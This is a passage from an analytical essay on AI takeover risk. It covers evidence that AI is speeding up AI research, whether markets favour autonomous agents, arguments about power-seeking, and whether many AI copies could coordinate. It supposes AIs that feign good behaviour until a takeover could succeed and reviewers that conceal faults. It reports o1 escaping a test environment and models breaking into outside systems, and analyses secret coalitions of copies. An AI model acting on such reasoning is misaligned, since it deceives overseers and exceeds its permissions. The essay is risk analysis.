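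The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only uncertainty about each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the gap, which are that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

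Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may have inflated the ratio, but the unreleased models made a lasting change in pace look more likely. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Anthropic had made one big jump with Mythos Preview and then returned to its old pace.

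METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. This estimate was subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the acceleration.

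Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In its August risk report, the company said AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put the figure just below two and admitted that it might be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

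### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers much more than twofold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The first step converts overall progress into software progress. Cotra treats AI capability as depending on *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all of the extra progress. To double the overall rate of progress, software would have to improve three times as fast if it had supplied half of past growth, or 2.5 times as fast if it had supplied two-thirds. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration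 and AI's share of it are both uncertain. This step assumes that gains on the index reflect gains in effective compute, and not just better preparation for the kinds of task it contains.

The next step is to estimate how much labour a given speed-up in software progress would take. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 1. Software progress then rises with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling its speed takes 4 to 9 times the labour. A 2.5-fold speed-up takes about 6 times the labour with equal weights, but about 4 times if labour has two-thirds of the weight and about 16 times if it has one-third.

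Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the number of human researchers grows at about its old rate, so AI has to add more and more labour just to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months AI might need to multiply the researchers' labour by about 10, though she calls this figure very uncertain. The adjustment depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how long AI has been driving the faster pace. She compares the tenfold increase to each researcher living through ten days for every day outside. This is worth more than hiring nine extra people per researcher, because large teams duplicate work and have to coordinate.

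Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The close match is weaker support than it appears, because staff voted with emoji and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) had warned that small samples, question framing and respondents' poor calibration made such answers hard to use.

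Other estimates are lower, though they cover earlier periods and narrower kinds of work. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Kwa (2026) calculated from the eightfold rise in code merged at Anthropic that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' productivity, provided the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed. Productivity could have risen from these levels to tenfold by October, but that would have been remarkably fast. A several-fold increase in research labour from AI seems a safer conclusion than a tenfold one.

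### What a doubled pace leaves open

METR's estimate compares the average pace of progress in two periods, so it cannot show whether progress is still accelerating. A one-time increase in pace could produce the same estimate as a steady increase.

The pace of AI progress has also doubled before. *METR Time Horizons* notes that gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index became roughly twice as fast in early 2024. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of models that reason at length before answering. Neither speedup required AI to do most of the research. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the doubling at Anthropic probably comes on top of the earlier one. Still, the earlier doubling shows that the pace can double without a runaway.

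The new case differs in its apparent cause. If AI is doing the extra work, better models should do more of it, whereas inventing reasoning models did not automatically lead to another invention of the same size. Cotra's last step also implies that AI would have to contribute more and more just to maintain the new pace. If her tenfold figure is right, Anthropic may be near the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated for self-sustaining acceleration, although models newer than the ones they compared score higher and so need a larger gain to meet it.

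The measurements so far cannot show whether a shortage of chips will stop the acceleration. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 0.714 instead of 1, speeding up software progress 2.5-fold takes about 11 times the labour, not 6. Software progress would also already be approaching its limit of 5.7 times the old pace. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, overall progress could then reach only three to four times its historical rate. A very large gain in labour might therefore mean that a shortage of chips has begun to limit progress, so Cotra's tenfold figure alone is not evidence of an explosion.

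Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That counts against an early halt, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding. The finding also comes from a company whose supply of chips was growing, so it is weak evidence about an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. Further measurements may be less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a capability update published on 20 November, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

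### How forecasters responded

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published a large revision to its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They take METR's report to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Crediting AI with 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9 gives about that figure. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. Their August forecasts had barely changed from the previous ones (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

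They focus on when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if those humans were the best in the world. Kokotajlo previously expected it soonest, with a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. They all now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

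| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's skill at choosing research directions | July to September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each extra index point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model in which AI speeds progress up by 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 |

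The results look consistent, but several of the methods draw on the same reports from Anthropic, so an error there would affect more than one row. The earliest date needs the most caution because it comes from the small share of model runs that matched METR's estimate, and those tend to be ones in which everything moves quickly. If the model failed to predict the acceleration because something in it is wrong, choosing its fastest runs would not fix that. Lifland and colleagues explored several possible faults without reaching strong conclusions. When they also required AI's contribution in May to have been only 1.2 times, the forecast moved later.

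Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was also surprised. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. He may still be right. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's true pace were 1.3 times its old one. If that is the true pace, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI has made progress about 1.24 times as fast, and most of the reason for the November revision would disappear.

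## Whether the market selects for autonomous agents with long horizons

Very fast progress in AI could still leave the world with nothing more than excellent tools. An AI that designs a chip on request and then stops gives its owner an advantage, but it has no side of its own. To overpower humanity, an AI would have to keep pursuing some aim while people tried to stop it. Many writers expect the market to supply AI of that kind, because agents earn more than tools. But customers might be paying for any of these:

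- AI that finishes long tasks, such as writing a whole program instead of a few lines;
- AI that acts without approval, for instance by sending an email that nobody has read;
- AI with lasting aims, which it carries from one task to the next and pursues even when nobody has asked it to.

A system can have one of these without the others. A translation program might spend a week on a novel and keep nothing from it afterwards. A bank's fraud filter blocks card payments all day without human approval but does no planning.

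Takeover arguments depend on AIs having lasting aims, because a takeover would take patience. Karnofsky imagines AIs that behave well at work until they have a real chance of success, and an AI whose aims end with each task has no reason to wait. A single task might also give it a reason to wait if the task were long and open-ended enough, such as spending five years making one company dominant. Sales figures can show that people want AIs to do long tasks and will let them act without approving each step, but they are very little evidence of whether those AIs have lasting aims.

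### Why agents might beat tools

In the early 2010s Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. A *tool*, in his sense, calculates which action would best meet some criterion and shows the result to a person. An *agent* makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Programmers can usually separate the two steps, so he expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI.

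Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that competition will instead favor autonomous agents. People would rather be taken to their destination than given directions. Having a person approve every action also slows the system down. By Amdahl's law, if a human overseer causes half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, better software can at most double the firm's speed. The overseer may eventually make the decisions worse, too. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick.

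Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always choose to only give advice, so the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. A system also learns faster if it can choose which examples to study, which experiments to run and how long to think.

The argument about speed is a good reason to expect AI that acts without approval. The argument about intelligence mostly concerns choices inside a computation, and a program that picks its own training examples need not have goals beyond the task. Neither argument gives customers a reason to want AI with lasting aims. The same is true of Carlsmith's premise about incentives, which covers systems that have an objective only once someone gives them a task. He argues well that planning is useful, but this doesn't show that the plans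 will outlast the task.

*Tools want to become agents* suggests another way for a tool to gain authority. If someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses only the resources they already have, those resources include the tool itself, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. The person still has to agree, but people who have done well by following a tool's advice may not object.

### Drexler's world of services

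In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes an economy that reaches the same level of ability without a general agent. He observes that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem. No single service needs every ability. A growing economy does need a way to develop new services, but automated research can provide that as another service. He calls the result *comprehensive AI services*. Some of these services would be agents, but with bounded jobs.

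On this view, strong optimisation makes a system safer. The harder developers push a component to do its task with as little time and computing power as possible, the less capacity it has left for anything else, including thinking about world domination.

Drexler accepts that AI will take over decisions where speed is critical, such as launching defensive missiles, but he expects people to keep control of strategy, where they have more time and more to lose. US nuclear strategy, for example, took decades of planning, even though it provides for an immediate response to an attack. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so leaders can benefit from its judgement without giving up their authority.

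This is a strong reply to the claim that only a general agent could be useful enough to sell, but it has weak points. Carlsmith describes a company that splits a chief executive's job between several systems. One generates plans, another predicts their profits, another predicts whether a panel of people would judge them legal and ethical, and another divides them into tasks. None of these systems is trying to enrich the company, but together they plan as if they were. Drexler also suggests that leaders who are short of time could scan a menu of options and make a gut choice, but most of the influence may then lie with whatever wrote the menu.

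The industry has also developed differently from his picture of many specialised components. Companies train a few general models and use copies of them for different jobs, which makes a general agent much easier to build than he supposed. But a copy can do one job and stop, so his argument about bounded tasks still holds.

Drexler claims that ordinary commercial and military incentives don't explain well why anyone would build dangerous agents. He still thinks that advanced services would make such agents easier to build, and that somebody probably will build them unless others prevent it.

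### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is the best-known evidence that AI is moving towards longer work. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI on the same tasks six times and fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the AI's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and k measures how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which P is 50%.

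METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* clarifies that a time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can do, not how long it can be left running. AIs typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The tasks are neater than most paid work, since each is self-contained and can be scored by a computer. The people being timed are also new to the project, so a two-hour task might take an experienced employee much less time.

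Customers often need a success rate far above 50%. If k were 1, an AI with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* points out that reliability matters most when success is hard to check and failure does serious harm. Unlike much software work, military operations are not easy to check or undo.

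A model with a 50% success rate can still be useful, because it may complete some tasks reliably. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that learns which tasks the model reliably completes can delegate those.

The measurements are least reliable for the long tasks that matter most here. When METR (2026) enlarged the test in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks barely get harder for AI between two minutes and 30 minutes of human time.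 Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so the horizon can double steadily without ability improving steadily.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models kept improving exponentially at some kinds of work but were weaker at work that needed judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

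All of this is evidence about long tasks. An AI could have a horizon of a year and still ask permission before every purchase.

### Agents with accounts and money

The consumer agents of 2026 are better evidence about approval. On 2 December OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things on their own initiative, using any accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its Muse agent in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*.

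Millions of people evidently like the idea of an AI that acts for them. The figure is weaker evidence of how much authority they give it, because someone who lets Muse read a calendar counts the same as someone who lets it spend their savings.

Personal agents can have lasting aims in a limited sense. A user might tell one to keep the house supplied with coffee, and it could do so for years. But that aim is the user's instruction, and the user can cancel it. An AI that seized power would need an aim that persisted even after the user cancelled it, and it is hard to see who would pay for such an agent.

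Firms have more at stake than someone buying coffee. Some of the best evidence on what they delegate comes from AI companies, which understand the technology and have strong reasons to use it. Yet as of August, Claude did none of Anthropic's research fully autonomously, and OpenAI's staff still set the company's research priorities. Most other firms probably delegate less, although a careless start-up might delegate more.

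Formal authority can also hide a lack of real oversight, because an organisation can truthfully say that a person approves every decision even if nobody has time to refuse one. Branwen describes how the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough people to oversee its drones, and finds signs that the workload was turning these overseers into rubber stamps.

### What holds autonomy back

Branwen allows that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together could slow the adoption of agents. His own example of fast trading shows why. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour. Competition had pushed people out of the process, so nobody could find the fault in time.

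Liability gives firms a reason to keep people involved. If an agent signs a bad contract or orders the wrong parts, a customer who can't pass the loss to the developer will want to review such decisions first. In some fields the law requires human involvement. Drexler notes that medical research requires human oversight of experiments and clinical use, so a system that removed the overseers would not be doing the job. Firms also need to explain mistakes to auditors, insurers and courts, which is easier with a record of short steps, each with a clear purpose, than with a month of work by one agent.

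Splitting work up can also make it more reliable. Suppose a project has ten steps and an agent gets each right 95% of the time. If nobody checks, the whole project has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of being right. If a reviewer catches and fixes nine out of ten errors after each step, that chance rises to about 95%. A firm can therefore get long projects from an AI that is only reliable at short tasks.

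But checking takes up a larger share of the total time as the agent gets faster. If each step takes the agent an hour and each check takes a person ten minutes, checking accounts for about 14% of the total time. That share rises to 91% if the agent needs only a minute per step. People are then much more tempted to stop checking, especially if the checks have rarely found anything.

Firms could have other AIs do the checking. Drexler recommends using independent systems that compete to find faults in each other's work. This keeps the speed and much of the safety, as long as the reviewers don't conceal the faults they find.

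The market is therefore likely to favour long tasks, and to drop human approval first where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. Lasting aims would more plausibly arise as a side effect of training. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whether or not its makers want that. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of a test environment to fix a broken test. The example shows a model being dangerously resourceful in pursuing its task, but not that the model had aims that outlasted the task.

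### From useful power to catastrophic power-seeking

Even an AI with lasting aims might not seek power on the scale of a takeover. The usual reason to expect it to is that power helps with almost any aim. Thorstad separates three claims that this reasoning tends to run together:

- power would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them;
- a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power;
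- they would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So the usefulness of power doesn't show that an agent will pursue it regardless of what else it values. And most people who pursue some money or influence don't want to rule the world.

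Writers often try to fill the gap by arguing that AI will be misaligned. Thorstad replies that slight misalignment is harmless, giving the example of an AI that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea. A catastrophe requires an AI that cares far too little about avoiding human disempowerment, or that values something else enough to disempower humanity for it. Known failures are much less severe than this, and many come from very simple systems. One such system, an agent trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful, went on to cut down all the trees in new environments.

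He thinks language models are less likely to misread their goals so badly. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. But a model's answer in a chat is weak evidence of how it would act during a long task. The models that broke into outside companies' systems during security tests in 2026 could presumably have explained why that was wrong.

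Thorstad's objections to the mathematical arguments are stronger. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain sense, most goals favour keeping options open, and suggested that most agents would therefore resist shutdown. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down, which is a single permanent state, or enter a room with three states and stay in whichever it likes best. Of all the ways to assign four different rewards to these four states, only a quarter give shutdown the highest reward, so three-quarters of the possible goals favour staying on.

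We could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", which an agent can never leave and where it can only do harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states, it contains the highest reward in nine-twelfths of the orders. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep for ever, and engineers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. This sounds absurd because a sensible agent would see Dreamland's states as much the same, so counting states was also a poor guide to how agents would treat shutdown.

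Training also doesn't produce goals by randomly rearranging them. Thorstad gives the example of his own preference for helping an old lady across the street over robbing her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime, but that doesn't mean he has his actual values by luck.

### When power is worth the risk

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, accepts that earlier arguments had gaps and tries to establish how much of the claim is true. He defines power without referring to any particular goal. An agent has more power in one position than in another if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes, from the first. He then considers an agent that has unknown goals and always maximises its expected success.

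Such an agent is more likely to choose one position over another if the first offers everything the second does and something more. If the first position widens the agent's options in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. The result also applies to survival, since a destroyed agent has no options.

Tarsney proves that when choices open some options and close others, as real choices usually do, no measure of power can always predict what an agent with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome would choose the first position, while an agent that only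 wants to bring one about would choose the second.

| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it rules one out | Chance if it raises one |
|---|---|---|
| Happy with any outcome but one | 100% | 83% |
| Happy with only one outcome | 33% | 50% |

An agent that is easy to please wants the power to prevent outcomes, while one that is hard to please wants the power to promote them. Nobody can say which position is more powerful, in a way that predicts behaviour, without knowing something about the agents' goals.

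The prediction becomes much firmer when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would prefer such power to a position with little influence. Tarsney expects this to matter if future AI has a good chance of gaining such power, but much less in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope to gain it and trying is risky.

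This partly answers Thorstad, because it gives a reason to pursue power on a catastrophic scale and not just in modest amounts. But it doesn't show that real AI would have the required goals. Tarsney explicitly leaves open whether alignment is hard and whether the goals of real systems will be anything like random. An AI with a strong aversion to seizing power might refuse to do so even when it would serve its other goals. Power in Tarsney's sense is also closer to Bales's power-to than to power-over, so an AI could gain it without anyone else losing.

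The remaining disagreement depends on an AI's chance of taking over successfully and how much it values continued cooperation with people. If the AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0, and continued cooperation at v, and cares only about these outcomes, it will try to take over when its chance of success is greater than v. If people already let it achieve most of its aims, v might be 0.95, and it would need to be almost certain of success. If people would never allow its aims, v might be 0.05, and a one-in-ten chance would be enough.

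An AI's motive for a takeover therefore depends partly on how likely the takeover is to work. Anything that lowers its chance of success, such as independent reviewers or limits on its accounts, also reduces its reason to try. An AI that could count on help from thousands of copies of itself would have a better chance, and so a stronger reason to try.

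## Whether many copies of an AI can act as one

Copies of an AI would be much help in a takeover only if there were many of them. Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay estimates how many copies there could be of the first AI able to do whatever a person can do from a computer. Training such an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just finished training one already has enough chips to run a great many copies.

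Karnofsky based his inputs on a report by Cotra. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ operations and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Cotra's central estimate of the operations each copy would need was ten times higher, which would have given about 30 million copies.

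### The count with 2026 figures

Training runs are still far smaller than the one Karnofsky imagined. The largest with a known size, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* puts the newest models at about 10²⁷. A new count can use these assumptions:

- training takes 10²⁷ operations;
- the model uses 1.2 trillion parameters, the commenter's estimate, for each token (a word or part of a word), at two operations per parameter;
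- chips work as efficiently when running the model as when training it;
- a copy matches a person if it produces 240,000 tokens in eight hours, a figure that Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* bases on human thinking speed.

The training budget would then cover about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ tokens, enough to run 1.6 million copies non-stop for a year. The last two assumptions are generous, because chips are usually partly idle when they run a model, and GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens on METR's tasks to do what a person does in a working day.

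Hardware figures give a rough estimate of how many copies a developer could run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for 21.9 days and then on about 10,500 for about four weeks. A benchmark in Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) replays real coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that one GB300 can serve 57.5 agents. If Beam needs about as much computing power to run as the model in the benchmark, the chip time used to train it could have run about 67,000 agents for a year, and the 10,500 chips could have run about 600,000 at once.

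| Basis of the count | Copies running non-stop for a year |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky's inputs from 2022 | 300 million |
| 2026 training run, at the speed of human thought | 1.6 million |
| 2026 training run, with GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks | 50,000 to 500,000 |
| Beam's training hardware | 67,000 |

Even the highest of the new counts is only about 1/200 of Karnofsky's. But the compute used in training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, and at that rate a run of 10³⁰ operations is a little over four years away. The new counts are also of agents that cannot yet do everything a remote worker can.

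Counting the whole industry's chips gives much larger numbers. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses forecasts of memory production to estimate how many AI chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, those chips could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on the best models. Because agents can work all 168 hours of the week, that equals the hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. A cheaper model would allow about 1.9 billion agents. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions are therefore plausible fairly soon, but only across the whole industry. A company with a tenth of the chips could run 3 million to 17 million agents on the best models.

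### What the copies would need

Having something in common does not by itself make a group act together. Nearly a billion people are left-handed, for example, and they have never acted as a faction. Copies of an AI have far more in common than left-handers do, but they would still need a way to turn what they share into a joint plan. In a footnote, Karnofsky says he does not go into how AIs would coordinate, but suggests they could open email accounts and write to each other.

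To act together against people, copies of an AI need compatible aims, a way to recognise each other, a way to communicate, a division of labour and a reason not to defect. Email would meet only some of these needs. The copies share *weights*, the parameter values that training produces, but each has its own *context*, the instructions and other text it is working from.

Shared weights give the copies the same habits and whatever lasting aims training has produced. But most of what a copy is trying to do at any moment comes from its instructions. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) gives the example of a prompt telling several agents they are a team of expert researchers writing a report on climate change. With other prompts, the same copies could be opposing lawyers in a lawsuit. Even a lasting aim in the weights might divide them. Copies that all want a particular company to succeed have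 the same goal, but if each copy wants to keep itself running, they are rivals for the same chips.

Shared weights might also give copies a recognisable writing style, but a person or another model could imitate it. A copy that received a message proposing a revolt would therefore have to consider that the sender might be an investigator.

Having the same weights gives copies of an AI a common language but not a way to exchange messages. Copies working on one company's research project may share files and message each other all day because their work requires it. Copies that handle billing for two different hospitals have no such connection unless someone provides one or they find one.

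Division of labour is harder for identical copies. If two copies see the same list of jobs and reason in the same way, both may choose the same job. Something outside the weights has to make them differ, such as a numbered role in the prompt or a coordinator that hands out tasks.

The hardest requirement to meet may be that each copy has a reason not to defect, for example by reporting the others in return for something it wants. Douglas Hofstadter's idea of *superrationality* suggests that copies could trust each other anyway, because each can expect the other to reach the same decision. Suppose two copies each get 3 points if both stay loyal and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If a copy thinks there is a probability c that the other will make the same choice, loyalty has an expected value of 3c and defection has an expected value of c + 5(1 −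 c). Loyalty is better if c is above 5/7, or about 71%.

Copies with the same prompt might match that often, but copies with different jobs and information might not. Many decision theorists also reject the reasoning because one copy's loyalty does not cause the other's.

A plot involving more copies is harder to keep secret, unless the copies all make the same decision. If each of 1,000 copies independently has a 1% chance of exposing the plot, the chance that none of them does is about 0.004%. If they all make the same decision, that chance is 99%.

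### Experiments without communication

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether copies can cooperate when they cannot talk, using about 53,000 games with 13 models. In the two-player games, two copies of a model saw the same payoff table, learned that they were playing against the same model, and chose at the same time. Each game lasted one round. A score of 1 meant the best joint result, −1 the worst, and 0 the result of a poor *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice.

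Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved the best joint result in five of seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna achieved or came close to it in four. Most of the 11 smaller models did fairly well when both copies had to make the same choice. When the copies had to make different choices, several of the smaller models scored below −0.5 because both copies kept picking the same option.

These scores may overstate how well copies understand each other. If one option in the table is best for both players, two strangers could both choose it without thinking about each other. Sinishaw and colleagues told every model that it faced a copy, so their results don't show how much that information helped.

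Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) did vary that information in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, and it made cooperation worse. In one of their games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to say which it is. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. She and Bob have never agreed what the light means, so the sensible choice is to remove the wall, which guarantees them a net 5 points.

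As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when the researchers told it that Bob was an identical copy. Instead it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, which told Bob nothing. Told the same thing, two smaller models that had removed the wall more than 95% of the time did so only about half the time when they saw a dog. The models acted as though the light had a meaning that they and their copies would naturally share, but they had no such meaning. Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, consistently used the light to mean "cat". This let it cooperate with itself but not with GPT-5.2, which in one game took the light to mean "dog".

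Copies of GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast often failed in seven of the nine games. Newer models have not consistently improved. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a *focal point*. People who cannot talk often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out. This explains much of the difference between the two experiments, because a payoff table may have an option that stands out, but nothing about a light suggests a cat.

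Hayler and colleagues fixed the problem with the light by giving all the models the same short text of principles for coordination, after which the models consistently took the safe 5 points. An automated search could also find principles that worked better than ones people had written. The failures are therefore weak evidence against a coalition whose members can talk, because one message could give them an agreed plan, but they are better evidence against the idea that copies would know what to do without such a message.

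Neither experiment tested whether AI systems favour their own kind over people, because no model had to choose between helping a copy and helping a human. But GPT-5.6 Luna's result in the prisoner's dilemma counts against automatic loyalty to copies. In that game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Luna got only about half the possible benefit from cooperating with itself.

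### Larger teams and human organisations

Sinishaw and colleagues also ran games with four to six copies, divided into two teams. With two options to choose from, eight of the 11 models did worse than the poor equilibrium in three of the types of game. With three options, nearly every model did worse than that equilibrium in nearly every type, although adding options had made little difference in the two-player games. With one partner, a copy has only one other choice to predict, but with several it has to guess how they will divide among the options. No frontier model played the team games, because running them would have cost too much, and frontier models might do better.

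Human organisations face a version of this problem. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a thousand form about 500,000, so the members of a large organisation cannot all consult one another and rely on a hierarchy instead. If each manager supervises ten people, a million workers need six layers of management and about 111,000 managers. Managers remain about a tenth of the total as the organisation grows, but information passes through more layers, and some of it gets lost or distorted.

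The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff, so people can already coordinate on that scale. But they do it openly, with payrolls, contracts and courts, whereas a secret coalition of AIs could not sue a member that broke its promise.

Copies would avoid some of the difficulties that groups of people face. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that new copies can start with identical weights and contexts and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. They would also presumably not leave to found a competitor. Their speed would help too. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. A thousand such copies could do as much thinking as 50,000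 people, with far fewer handovers.

But a person or a copy still has to divide the work, notice duplication and combine the results. In eight hours, a thousand copies producing 240,000 tokens each would produce 240 million in total, so a coordinator would probably have to work from summaries, as human managers do. Trammell argues that only a limited number of AI researchers can work together productively at any given time, and that raising the limit is itself a research problem. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, to find the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. He says researchers have barely studied the question. Results from teams of six don't show whether a million agents could work together productively.

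Copies also lack variety. Trammell notes that copies of current models have highly correlated biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects further training to make AI teams more diverse eventually. That would weaken a coalition of copies, because the more their thinking differs, the less each can rely on the others to decide as it does.

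### Failing together without a plan

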